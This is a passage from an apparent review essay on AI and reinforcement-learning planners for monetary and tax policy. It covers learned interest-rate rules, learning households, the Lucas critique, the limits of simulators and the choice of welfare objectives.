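The nonlinear economy fits the data better, but in it a higher interest rate raises inflation when output is below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer call this surprising and suggest that it reflects the 1990s, when the US economy recovered from a slump while inflation fell, partly because computers were getting cheaper. More generally, past data can mislead because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often appear together even if the rates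 are holding inflation down.

Whatever its cause, this feature makes the central bank's task easier. Normally a bank that faces high inflation in a slump has to choose which problem to make worse. In the nonlinear economy it can improve both by cutting rates. The Taylor rule does badly there because it keeps rates too high in a slump, which pushes inflation up and output down. The "balanced-approach" rule, the Taylor rule with twice the weight on output, avoids this problem and sets rates much like the two learned linear rules. Some of the 43% therefore probably comes from exploiting a quirk in the fitted equations, although the paper doesn't measure how much.

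Like the trained system in the pandemic study, the learned rules also benefit in the replay from hindsight and from a score that the real decision-makers were not trying to improve. The Federal Reserve targeted inflation only implicitly in those years, and it may have wanted to keep rates steady, which the formula does not reward. The learned rules also use exact figures for inflation and the output gap, while real officials have early estimates that statisticians later revise.

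So the learned rules would have scored better if the fitted equations were true and had stayed the same under the new rule, but this doesn't establish that Americans would have had steadier prices and jobs. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that people might have changed their behaviour under a new rule, but expect the effect to be small because the central bank's overall goal stays the same.

They also tested the learned linear rules in 11 other models of the economy, where the rules generally kept inflation and output steadier than the common rules did. This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody had tuned the rules to those models. The test did not include the nonlinear rules, which had produced the largest gain. One of those rules sets lower rates when the economy is overheating and inflation is above target, possibly because that combination was rare in the program's training.

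### When does a nonlinear rule help?

Flak built an economy in which the answer depends only on how people form expectations of inflation. If inflation was 4% last quarter, people expect about 3.5%, but if it was 1%, they still expect about 1.9%. Expectations therefore help sustain high inflation but do little to sustain low inflation.

Before using this economy, Flak tested the method in a simplified one with a known best rule, much as Zheng and colleagues had tested their tax planner against the Saez formula. The learned rule missed the inflation target by an average (root mean square) of 2.48 points, compared with 2.47 for the best possible rule and 2.54 for a Taylor rule. The program had learned its task, but even the best possible rule was only slightly better than the Taylor rule.

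In the full economy, the learned rule sees inflation, the output gap and the previous interest rate. Unlike the Taylor rule, it doesn't see the natural rate, which real central banks can only estimate. Flak compared the rules under three versions of how people form expectations:

| How expectations respond to inflation | Loss under the Taylor rule | Taylor rule with a realistic error in the natural rate | Learned rule |
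|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| As best fits US data | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Much more strongly when inflation is far from target | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.51 |

The learned rule does no better than the ordinary Taylor rule in the first row, but halves the loss in the last. The curved version of expectations fits the data only about 1% better than the straight line, so the data are barely enough to distinguish the first two rows. A central bank would therefore have little evidence on whether the learned rule would help in its economy.

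The 11% gain in the middle row is also weaker than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from smoother interest rates, which the original Taylor rule isn't designed to produce. If the loss leaves out rate smoothness, the learned rule's lead is about 0.5%. When Flak searched for the best weights on inflation and output in the Taylor rule, without adding any smoothing, the lead on the full loss fell to 6%. The one smoothed rule in the comparison moves only 15% of the way to its target rate each quarter, and it did worse than the ordinary Taylor rule. A rule with moderate smoothing would have been a fairer comparison and might have closed more of the gap.

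However, the learned rule had less information. A version given the natural rate had a loss about 26% below the original Taylor rule's.

### The floor under interest rates

A central bank can't cut its rate far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. Both studies set the floor at exactly zero, and this floor is one of the best reasons to expect a nonlinear rule to do better than a linear one.

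Suppose the interest rate is 2% and a recession calls for a cut of four percentage points. The central bank can cut only two before the rate reaches zero. If it expects this, it should cut sooner than it otherwise would, then keep the rate at zero for longer to make up for the stimulus it could not provide. A linear rule can't do this because it responds to a one-point fall in output by the same amount whether the rate is 8% or 1%, until the formula gives a negative number and the rate stops at zero. A linear rule that reacted strongly near zero would have to react just as strongly at higher rates.

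Flak's program learned this behaviour on its own. In a deep slump, it cuts the interest rate to zero faster than the Taylor rule does and keeps it there longer. With the rate at zero and output 2% below its sustainable level, it doesn't raise the rate until inflation reaches about 6%. Hinterlang and Tänzer found similar behaviour in one of their nonlinear rules, which sets the rate to zero whenever prices are falling, even if output is high.

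How much this helps is less clear. Hinterlang and Tänzer's data end before the 2008 financial crisis, so their equations are not based on any data from an economy at the floor. Flak's three-way comparison changes only how expectations form, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of handling the floor well. Both models also leave out other tools central banks have used at the floor, such as buying bonds.

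An early version of Flak's program dealt with the floor in another way, by keeping inflation permanently above target. This usually kept interest rates higher, which left more room to cut them. Some economists have proposed a higher inflation target for this reason. Flak considered the behaviour unrealistic and changed the simulator so that inflation expectations stay close to the target when inflation is low. The change made the model more like recent history, but it also shows how much a researcher's judgement about sensible behaviour can shape what the system learns.

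### A simple table beats a neural network

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared several learning methods in the same model economy. They fitted linear equations for inflation, unemployment and the output gap to US data from 1955 to 2025. In most versions, the central bank could raise or lower its rate by half a percentage point each quarter, or leave it unchanged. They describe nine learning methods, and their main table ranks six of them alongside three fixed rules.

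The winner was one of the oldest and simplest methods, called Q-learning. It divides the possible states of the economy into 1,512 boxes and keeps a running estimate of how well each action turns out in each box. These are some of the average scores over simulated periods of up to 20 years, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | −615 | 310 |
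| Deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
| Never changing the rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning | −786 | 447 |

The lead of 68 points over the Taylor rule is small compared with the variation between simulated periods. Each method was run for 100 to 200 periods. If the periods were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 40 to 60 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the top two methods negligible. SARSA works much like the winning method but came last, which is another reason for caution.

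In this simulated economy, a central bank that never changed its interest rate scored only 5% worse than one that followed the Taylor rule. Interest rates seem to matter fairly little in the simulation, which makes it a poor test of different ways to set them.

Standard control theory can calculate the best rule almost directly when the equations are linear and the loss is quadratic, as they are here. Flak points out that a central bank in that position doesn't need reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did not include this calculation in their comparison, so their ranking can't show how close any method came to the best possible score. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally matched or beat reinforcement learning wherever the problem was small enough for them to solve. The case for reinforcement learning in this field therefore depends on economies too large or too irregular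 for those methods.

### What if households learn too?

In the studies described so far, the central bank learns while everyone else follows fixed equations. Other researchers fix the central bank's rule and let a household learn how to live under it. They ask whether people who start out knowing nothing about the economy would arrive at the outcome the rule is meant to produce.

An interest-rate rule might not bring inflation to its target, because it can lead to more than one stable rate of inflation. Under a Taylor rule with a 2% inflation target, a natural rate of 2% and a floor at zero, the interest rate must equal the natural rate plus inflation in the long run. Inflation of 2% with an interest rate of 4% satisfies both the rule and this condition. So does inflation of −2% with an interest rate of zero, since the formula gives a rate of −2%, which the floor raises to zero. Economists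 call the second outcome a liquidity trap.

Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) studied an economy of this kind in *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*. The economy has an inflation target of 4% a year and a low-inflation trap at about 0.6%. A single household represents the whole population and decides how much to work, consume and save. Public debt can grow out of control if the government's tax rule doesn't raise taxes enough when debt rises.

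Economists usually model learning households as amateur statisticians, who forecast inflation and debt from past averages but otherwise make the best decisions. Such households can settle down under only two of the four combinations of monetary and tax rules. A household trained by reinforcement learning, which knows only its own satisfaction, could reach all four:

| Response of interest rates to inflation | Do taxes rise enough to control debt? | Household that forecasts from averages | Household trained by reinforcement learning |
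|---|---|---|---|
| More than one for one | Yes | Settles | Can settle |
| More than one for one | No | Does not settle | Can settle |
| Less than one for one | Yes | Does not settle | Can settle |
| Less than one for one | No | Settles | Can settle |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021), an earlier version of the study, also reported that learning households could solve the model under every combination. If real people resemble these households, an economy could get stuck in states that the usual theory rules out, including some that a central bank would want to avoid.

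The 2025 version gives reasons to read "can settle" cautiously. In the standard case, the simulated household reached the predicted behaviour after about 750,000 steps but then moved away from it, because it had no signal to stop learning. To keep it there, Chen and colleagues froze each of its choices once that choice came within 0.01% of the right value. This works only if the researchers already know the right value, and real households have nobody to tell them when to stop learning. In these tests, they also confined the household to a region within about 1% of the answer.

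When Chen and colleagues let the household explore a region containing both inflation rates, it settled at the central bank's target, even though it would have been slightly better off in the low-inflation trap. That is reassuring for a central bank, but the learning took 5 to 10 million steps. Each step is a quarter of a year, so a single household would need 1.25 to 2.5 million years. They suggest that people learn from one another, in which case a million households could gather a million steps of experience in one quarter, but they don't specify how people would share that experience.

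The household learned nothing until the researchers cut the learning steps to a ten-thousandth of the software's default size, and it learned much more slowly from some random starting points than from others.

### A household that notices only large changes

*Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?* (Shi, 2025) studies how such a household responds when monetary policy changes. The study comes from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. The simulated central bank controls the growth of the money supply rather than an interest rate. The money supply stays constant for about 27 simulated years, then starts to grow by 1% a day without warning. The household then has about 60 years to adapt.

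Money loses value quickly under the new regime, so a household that understood the economy perfectly would cut its money holdings by around 90%. Even after 60 years, the learning household had cut its holdings by only 22% to 25%. The larger cut came from a version that experimented more.

The change was enormous, since growth of 1% a day would multiply prices about 38 times in a year. Shi reports that the household struggles to notice smaller changes because they make too little difference to its rewards. Central banks usually move their rates by a fraction of a percentage point, and a planner that tested such a move on this household might conclude that it has no effect. Shi also didn't fit most of the model's numbers to data, so the 22% to 25% illustrates slow adaptation but doesn't estimate it.

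Shi finds that inflation settles at about 1.5% a day when the household experiments less, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the model. Prices can rise faster than the money supply only while people keep reducing the real value of the money they hold. A total reduction of 22% would let prices rise half a percentage point a day faster than the money supply for only about 50 days.

These studies leave out the most important step in the AI Economist, in which the planner and the people under it learned together. Flak has begun to experiment with households that update their inflation forecasts as they gain experience, and suggests making them a second reinforcement learning system. Training a central bank against Chen and colleagues' household would be slow, because the household took a long time to learn even under a single fixed rule.

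### From research papers to rate decisions

Central banks have taken an interest in this work. Hinterlang is an economist at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which published the paper. The Bank of England published the 2025 study of learning households. Both papers carry a notice that the views are their authors' and not the bank's. None of the studies here reports a central bank setting its rate with a learned rule.

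Even the Taylor rule is only advice. Flak notes that Federal Reserve officials regularly consult simple rules like it but also rely on judgement. Jerome Powell, who later became the Fed's chair, said in 2017 that he could not think of a critical and complex human activity that a simple equation could safely replace. Flak hopes that a trained rule will one day be another input to the discussion. Wang and colleagues also say that these systems could support decisions but are not ready to guide them directly.

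In a first test in FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, Flak's learned rule did modestly better than the Taylor rule, with a 5% lower loss. It kept inflation closer to target, but unemployment strayed slightly further from its sustainable level and interest rates moved more.

Flak also fed the main learned rule the figures available to officials at the time, from 1965 to 2020. Its recommendations had a correlation of 0.87 with the Federal Reserve's actual rates, compared with 0.77 for the Taylor rule. This shows that the learned rule is not wildly different from past policy, but not that it would have produced better results. The match also depended on how economists had estimated the output gap. When the estimates varied more or less than those in the simulator, the learned rule matched the actual rates less well than the Taylor rule did.

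Officials would hesitate to follow the learned rule because it can call for large, sudden changes. In 2024, when the Federal Reserve had been holding its rate at about 5.25%, the rule called for a change of around 1.5 points. Flak considers anything above half a point far out of line with the bank's past behaviour, and suggests retraining the system with a heavier penalty for abrupt changes.

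## Will rules tuned on simulated people still work on real ones?

The learned interest-rate rules did well in replays of American history, but the replays assumed that people would respond to a new rule as they had to the old one. Every planner trained in a simulator relies on a similar assumption. The best-known objection is the Lucas critique, and economists still disagree about how much it matters.

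### Lucas's argument

In the 1970s, economists often compared policies by fitting equations to past data and using them to calculate each policy's effects. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such calculations provided no useful information about what a policy would do. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes the equations too.

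Lucas's most famous example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. The leading statistical models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting more inflation. Lucas described a small model economy in which the pattern appears in the data but the government can't use it to keep unemployment lower.

Sellers in this economy see the price of their own product, but not the general level of prices. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up. They assume that it is a bit of both and produce somewhat more. For the whole economy,

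output above normal = s × (inflation − expected inflation),

where s measures how strongly sellers respond to a surprise. Higher output usually means lower unemployment.

Suppose s is 0.5, and inflation has varied around 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. An economist will find that each extra point of inflation comes with 0.5% more output. The government therefore raises average inflation to 6% and expects output to stay 2% above normal. This works only until people come to expect 6%, when output returns to normal but inflation stays at 6%.

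Even s, the share of a price surprise that sellers treat as specific to their own product, depends on the policy. If product-specific price movements have the same variance as the general price level, s is one half. If erratic policy then triples the variance of the general price level, s falls to one quarter.

The economist's equation was accurate until the policy changed, so more data would not have helped. Lucas pointed out that forecasters did well by adjusting their equations as errors appeared, which works for the next few quarters but can't show what an untried policy would do.

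The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect business investment, assuming that firms believed each change to be permanent. But governments often offer tax credits for investment only during recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon will hurry to use it. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after five. Switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as their method implied, though Lucas thought a more realistic model of delays would lower this figure somewhat.

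### Modelling what stays fixed

The standard remedy is to model what a new rule should leave unchanged, mainly people's preferences and constraints, and to recalculate their best choices under every rule. The planner who foresaw the workers' response in the two-worker economy did this.

Lucas added that a government can predict how people will respond to a rule only if it explains the rule and they understand it. An economist can calculate people's best response to a stable, published tax, but not to a series of unexplained changes, because nobody can tell what people will expect next.

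A harder problem is that nobody observes preferences directly. Suppose the two workers, with skills of 1 and 3, have always lived under a flat tax of 20%, and supply 0.8 and 2.4 units of labour. The effort cost in the original example, which gives an elasticity of 1, fits these figures perfectly, but so does another that gives an elasticity of 0.25. A planner who assumed the second would set a tax of 76% to help the poorer worker, and would expect that worker's utility to rise by 1.05. If the first is correct, that utility would instead fall from 1.12 to 0.94.

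Workers in both versions of the economy maximise utility and adapt to every tax, so the error doesn't come from ignoring people's responses. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) makes the general point that data from a single regime can't show that a number would still hold after a policy change. Data from several regimes can show only that it held through the changes that actually happened.

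Models based on forward-looking choices don't always do better in practice. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested small models used for monetary policy and found that some forward-looking ones may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit the data better.

### How much does it matter in practice?

Around 1980, the Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation. Many studies found no significant shift in equations fitted to American data after this change, though Lucas's argument implies there should have been one. *The Lucas critique in practice*, which reviewed the articles in a large citation index that cite Lucas, found virtually no evidence for the critique.

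In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) simulated an economy where people look ahead, so the critique certainly applies. The simulated central bank changed its rule about as much as the Federal Reserve did. Rudebusch then fitted equations that use only past values to the simulated data, as an economist unaware of people's expectations might do. The equations appeared remarkably stable despite the rule change.

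A formula from a simpler version of the model helps to explain this. It gives the share of an output gap that carries over into the next quarter, according to the fitted equation. The table applies it to a central bank that responds weakly to inflation and output (with weights of 1.1 and 0.5) and to one that responds strongly (with weights of 2.5 and 1):

| Weight of expectations in people's decisions | Weak response | Strong response |
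|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Low (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Medium (0.3 to 0.9) | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| High (0.8 to 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.37 |

In the second and third rows, which Rudebusch considers consistent with real data, the number changes by less than 0.1. A change that small is hard to detect in a few decades of quarterly figures and may not matter much for a decision.

*Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) had reached a different conclusion using another simulated economy, in which the critique was important but the usual statistical test could not detect it in small samples. If this is also true of real data, the many studies that found no shift are weak evidence against the critique. *The Lucas critique in practice* used the same kind of test in its main example, the demand for money in the UK.

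Rudebusch objected that Lindé's type of model reproduces the movements of real economies poorly. It also describes monetary policy in terms of the money supply, which is hard to interpret for much of the postwar period. In the published 2005 version of the paper, Rudebusch judged it unlikely that weak tests explained the apparent stability.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, then identified a flaw in the standard tests, which assume that an equation's errors are equally large before and after the policy change. In the United States the errors became smaller, and in Lubik and Surico's model the policy change alone was enough to cause this. When they allowed for the difference, they found shifts in both simulated and actual American data.

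Lindé seems to have been right that the tests could miss real shifts, so past failures to find any are not very reassuring. Rudebusch's other point still stands, because a real shift can be too small to change which policy is best. But this dispute is about central banks that changed the weights in a familiar kind of rule, so it provides little support for a planner that would replace a country's whole tax schedule.

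### Does machine learning help?

Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, argues that machine learning is subject to the critique because it, too, finds patterns in past behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, an airline uses past sales to learn how many travellers will stop buying business-class tickets as the price rises. The airline then changes its free-upgrade rules to favour people who buy expensive long-haul tickets. They are now more likely to be upgraded on short flights, so they become less willing to pay for business class. The old sales data can't show how much less willing they will be, so the airline needs a model of what travellers want and how they feel about risk.

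Experiments can help, and Fernández-Villaverde accepts that machine learning works well with experimental data. But a government can't change interest rates just to see what happens, the way a company can cheaply test a new web page. Small experiments also miss effects on the wider economy. For example, moving the drinks stand in one shop won't show whether a law making every shop do the same would change the national price of soda.

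Data are also scarce. Fernández-Villaverde counts 292 quarters of reliable US figures between 1947 and 2019, and says that training a complex neural network usually takes around 10 million observations. AlphaZero avoided this problem by generating its own games. A planner can also generate its own data in a simulated economy, but nobody knows the rules of human behaviour as exactly as AlphaZero's programmers knew the rules of chess.

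Fernández-Villaverde's most fundamental objection is that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among people who often have reasons to conceal it. For example, an economics department could use a spreadsheet to assign courses within hours, but professors can gain by misreporting which courses they would mind teaching. This objection is strong against an AI that allocates jobs and goods directly, but weaker against one that sets taxes, because people still make their own choices and the planner does not need to know their skills.

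### Does the AI Economist escape the critique?

Zheng and colleagues state that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers adapt along with the taxes. There is a good case for this, since the workers' elasticity comes from their learning in the simulation rather than from a fitted curve for how much people work. They even learned to game the tax system, which nobody had programmed them to do.

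But much about the workers stays fixed under every tax:

- They all have the same utility formula and labour costs. None of them cares whether a tax is fair or how much other workers earn.
- They choose from the same 50 actions, and can't hide income, emigrate, train for a better job or retire.
- They share one network and one learning method, with far more practice than any taxpayer could get.
- They always see the exact tax rates, the rate on their next coin and a list of everyone's incomes from the previous year, without names. Real taxpayers may not know their own marginal rate.

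If a real tax led people to respond in a way that this list rules out, further training would not reveal it.

The simulated workers are also only loosely tied to real data. Zheng and colleagues chose the skills and labour costs partly so that the trained workers' incomes would roughly match the 2018 US distribution. But very different preferences can fit the same data and lead to very different best taxes, as the two workers under a 20% tax show.

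Zheng and colleagues' claim is therefore correct within the game, where the workers do adapt, but the experiments provide no evidence that it holds for a real country. Their reason for using rational workers is that taxes involve high stakes and recur every year, so people have both a motive and a chance to learn. They also acknowledge that the simulation isn't grounded in real-world data, and call for future rules that work despite differences between simulation and reality.

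### What each kind of simulator holds fixed

The same question, what stays fixed when the rule changes, can be asked of any simulator:

| Simulator | What it holds fixed | Rule changes it may survive | Where it should break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted equations | Past relationships and the expectations behind them | Small changes to a familiar rule | A new kind of rule, or a lasting change in what people expect |
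| Utility-maximising agents | Goals, possible actions, information and way of learning | Large changes, if the goals are right and the model includes the main responses | Responses that the model leaves out, such as tax evasion |
| Behavioural clones | The way recorded people reacted to each situation | New rules that lead to familiar situations | Situations that nobody in the data faced |
| Prompted language models | The model's training and the personas | Possibly, rules like those in its training text | Rules that nobody has written about |

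Fitted equations, such as those in the interest-rate studies, have the advantage that their numbers come from real economies. Rudebusch's results suggest that they can be adequate when a central bank slightly changes the weights in its rule. But they can't predict the response to something that never varied in the data. For example, if a country has always had the same sales tax, no equation fitted to its history can measure the tax's effect.

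Utility-maximising agents can respond to a tax that no country has tried, so they are the natural choice for simulating large reforms. But the researcher has to list their possible responses in advance. A simulation that leaves out tax evasion might recommend a 70% top rate that would work well if everyone reported their income honestly.

Clones are similar to equations fitted to individuals, so the critique applies to them in much the same way. A clone with a memory can adjust during a game, but only as people in the recordings did. The clones in Democratic AI also react only to what players have already had, given and received, so they can't respond to an announcement. If a government said in December that a tax would rise in January, real people might move income into December, but these clones wouldn't react until the tax appeared in their payouts.

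A language model has the advantage of being able to read the announcement, and its training text may describe how people responded to similar reforms. But researchers then need to find out whether it is predicting a response or repeating a known result. A famous past reform is a poor test because the model may have read about the outcome. Language models have also misjudged the size of people's responses in simpler experiments.

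### Searching for the simulator's mistakes

Even a simulator that is right on average can mislead a planner that searches through many rules. Suppose 100 tax schedules all have a true welfare score of 100, and the simulator's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking schedule will have an estimated score of about 112.5. The planner will choose it and predict a gain of about 12.5, but the real gain will be zero.

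With 10,000 schedules to choose from, the predicted gain rises to about 19. This assumes the errors are independent. Similar schedules usually have similar errors, which makes the effect smaller. A stronger planner can therefore produce better results in simulation without producing better rules. The interest-rate program that benefited from an economy where higher rates raised inflation may be a real example.

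Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, measured the harm from a related mistake, treating uncertain estimates as exact. They simulated a central bank that chooses an interest rate path using estimates of how the economy responds. One version of the bank makes this mistake, while the other considers the whole range of values that the data allow and picks the path with the best average result.

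Each version was scored by its regret, or how much worse it did than a bank that knew the truth. The version that treated its estimates as exact typically had almost eight times as much regret as the version that allowed for uncertainty when the bank surprised the public every quarter, and three times as much when the bank announced its path in advance. For US policy in 2006 and 2007, allowing for uncertainty led to a smoother and more moderate path when the bank surprised the public.

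These results come from an economy whose basic equations were correct, so the bank was uncertain only about the numbers in them. A planner with an incomplete list of possible responses has a worse problem, because averaging over possible values for those numbers won't add the missing responses.

Clones also make the problem worse because they learn from people who lived under other rules. If the recorded taxes ranged from 10% to 40%, the clones' predictions at 30% are based on plenty of data, but their predictions at 80% depend on how the neural network extrapolates. Errors tend to grow as the planner moves away from the data, so some distant rules will look far better than they are, and a planner that picks the highest score will tend to choose one of them.

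### Can planners work around the problem?

One answer is to keep collecting data and retraining the clones as the rule changes, as in HCMD-zero. This works best near the end, when the rule barely changes and the clones have learned from people living under almost the same one, so their predictions for the final rule should be fairly reliable. They still can't show that a very different rule wouldn't be better. Each cycle also takes time, which is a minor problem for a half-hour game but a serious one for a pension system.

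Another answer is to train the planner on many kinds of simulated people. Consider again the two workers under a 20% tax, and suppose the planner gives equal weight to elasticities of 0.25 and 1. The tax with the best average result for the poorer worker is about 60%, rather than 76% or 44%. That worker gains in both cases:

| True elasticity | Poorer worker's utility at 20% | At 60% | At 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
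| 0.25 | 1.31 | 2.23 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The compromise gives up a little if the elasticity is 0.25 and avoids a loss if it is 1. But it fails if the elasticity is 2, which the planner never considered. Varied training protects only against the differences that researchers anticipate.

A government could also change its rules only slightly. Leeper and Zha (2003) developed a way to evaluate modest changes in monetary policy that accounts for the Lucas critique. Kitagawa and Martinalli similarly consider unannounced changes safe to analyse only if they are modest and brief, because people would eventually notice larger ones and adjust.

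Lucas objected to relying on people to adapt slowly to policy changes. Some responses are immediate. For example, people who know that a tax increase is temporary will immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income. Slow responses still matter, even if they come after the period the government is considering.

Small changes are a more useful way to learn. If the tax on the two workers rose from 20% to 25%, the poorer worker's labour would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 with an elasticity of 1, but only to 0.79 with an elasticity of 0.25. Seeing how much labour fell would help the government choose its next step. But it would have to wait for the full response each time, and a series of small steps could still add up to a large change that nobody had evaluated as a whole.

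Karten and colleagues suggest that voting makes the critique less of a problem. Voting helps by letting people remove a bad tax, but the critique is about predicting what a tax will do, and voting corrects mistakes only after people have lived with them.

Frequent elections, like those among the 100 simulated workers, could even make prediction harder. A real firm that expected the next government to reverse a tax would respond differently from one that expected the tax to last, as in Lucas's example of the investment credit. Karten and colleagues' workers have fixed skills, choose only their hours and don't save or invest, so next year's tax gives them no reason to change what they do today. So the simulation leaves out the kind of response to changing rules that most concerned Lucas.

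### A transformer in a textbook economy

A powerful enough neural network might be able to learn the underlying structure of an economy from data alone. In the blog post *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on data generated by a New Keynesian model, a standard model in which households and firms look ahead and a central bank sets interest rates. They then tested it on versions of the economy with settings it had never seen.

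The transformer's predictions for output, inflation and interest rates almost matched the true values over 50 periods. Its mean squared error was about a tenth that of a linear equation based on past values, the kind of method that Lucas criticised.

In the more relevant test, the transformer had to trace the effects of a single shock, such as an unexpected change in the interest rate. It usually got the initial direction right and the long-run size roughly right, but in between, its predictions swung too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. Gupta and Imas conclude that it had not fully learned the structure of the economy, and that the Lucas critique still applies.

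The forecasting result is also weaker than it first appears. After comments from readers, Gupta and Imas added a note explaining that the transformer had received the economy's settings and each period's shocks as inputs, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. They then ran a second test in which the transformer received only the economic outcomes, and report that it clearly beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden conditions from noisy data. But if the economy is linear and its shocks are normally distributed, no method can beat a Kalman filter that uses the true equations. The filter in this test probably didn't have them, so the comparison can't show how close the transformer came to the best possible forecast.

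Gupta and Imas could generate as much data as they liked, under many settings, from a simulated economy whose basic equations never changed, while a real country provides one history with only a few changes of policy. *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, a response to the post, omits this difference when it compares the result to chess. It welcomes both as examples of general methods with a lot of computing power beating systems built on human knowledge.

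*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) tries to make up for the lack of data by mixing real figures with millions of artificial histories generated by an economic model. A transformer trained on this mix learned to forecast some important features of the economy. But the artificial histories contain only the responses built into that model, and short-term forecasting is the one task Lucas thought the old models were suited to.

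### An experiment that would settle it for one rule

A field experiment could test these arguments directly. Consider a benefit for low-paid workers that shrinks by 60 cents for each extra dollar they earn. A planner could choose a separate rate for each of four income bands, with none above 60 cents, so that nobody would receive a smaller benefit at the same income. The experiment would have five steps:

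1. Researchers collect two years of records from 100 towns under the existing rule. They use the same records to build all four kinds of simulator, and train a planner in one of them.
2. They assign 20 towns at random to each of five groups. The first group keeps the existing rule, the second gets a small change to 55 cents, and the third gets the planner's rule. In the fourth, each town gets a different random rule that is about as far from the existing one as the planner's is. The fifth gets a simple rule that an economist has worked out from a formula.
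3. Before anything changes, the researchers publish every simulator's predictions for employment, earnings and welfare in each group.
4. The government explains the new rules to residents and guarantees them for at least five years, because people may respond differently to a rule that they expect to end soon.
5. The researchers compare the predictions with what happens, both in the first year and in the fifth.

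Everyone in a town has to get the same rules so that the experiment includes effects on local wages and prices. If earnings growth normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of two percentage points, 20 towns per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of about 1.8 points.

If the simulator predicted the small change well but was equally wrong about the random rules and the planner's rule, it would be unreliable far from its data. If it was accurate on average for the random rules but overestimated how well the planner's rule would work, the planner had probably exploited the simulator's errors. If the planner's rule produced no more welfare than the economist's, the government would have no reason to prefer it, even if the simulator had predicted the result accurately.

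## Who decides what the AI should aim for?

The experiment with 100 towns could show which rule produced the most welfare, but only after someone had decided how to measure welfare. The choice of measure can affect the result more than any improvement in the planner.

### Three workers and four taxes

Add another unskilled worker to the two-worker economy, so that the skills are 1, 1 and 3. Average income is now 11(1 − t)/3, and an unskilled worker's utility is

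(1 − t)²/2 + (11/3) × t(1 − t).

Its slope is (8 − 19t)/3, so both unskilled workers want a tax of 8/19, or about 42%. The skilled worker's utility falls as the tax rises, so that worker wants 0%. A 42% tax therefore beats any lower rate by two votes to one and any higher rate by three to none.

| What the planner maximises | Tax | Each unskilled worker's utility | Skilled worker's utility | Total income |
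|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility, or total income | 0% | 0.50 | 4.50 | 11.0 |
| The three utilities multiplied together | 29% | 1.01 | 3.01 | 7.8 |
| Total income × equality, as in the AI Economist | 31% | 1.02 | 2.91 | 7.6 |
| Utility of the worst-off worker, or votes | 42% | 1.06 | 2.40 | 6.4 |

All four planners predict the workers' responses perfectly, so a better simulator would not bring their taxes any closer together.

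The last two rows also show that a vote doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Raising the tax from 31% to 42% adds 0.04 to each unskilled worker's utility and takes 0.51 from the skilled worker's, but the higher tax still wins because more people prefer it.

### Formulas, votes and measured gains

Most AI tax planners follow a formula that researchers chose. The best argument for this is that anyone can read the formula and dispute it. A formula can also protect people who would always be outvoted. For example, a planner that maximises the utility of the worst-off people protects them no matter how few they are.

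The main weakness is that the outcome depends on the researchers' values, and they sometimes choose a target out of habit. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) still used the AI Economist's target, equality multiplied by productivity. *ADAGE* (2025) trained a planner to maximise households' welfare in the tax simulator TaxAI, and welfare rose because households worked less. The same change would have counted as a failure if the planner's only target had been output.

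Votes are the second possible source of the AI's objective. Koster and colleagues argue that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, and that training on votes means researchers don't have to choose the objective themselves. Voters can also consider things that nobody wrote into a formula, such as whether a rule seems fair. But a majority can vote for its own gain at a minority's expense.

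A planner can also aim for a measured gain to the group, such as the total coins that players earned in the common-pool game. Researchers can observe this total directly, without assuming how much people value money or leisure. Where cooperation makes the group richer, a larger total can leave everyone better off. But the total doesn't depend on who receives the money. In the three-worker economy, maximising total income leads to no tax at all. Somebody also still has to choose a formula by deciding what to measure.

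### Does majority rule protect minorities?

Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They argue that this problem is less serious for redistribution because the majority is the disadvantaged group: in their game, as in real income distributions, people with little outnumber people with a lot. For other questions, they suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the planner's objective, much as laws protect minorities now. In the preprint's supplement, they say they neither recommend nor oppose such protections.

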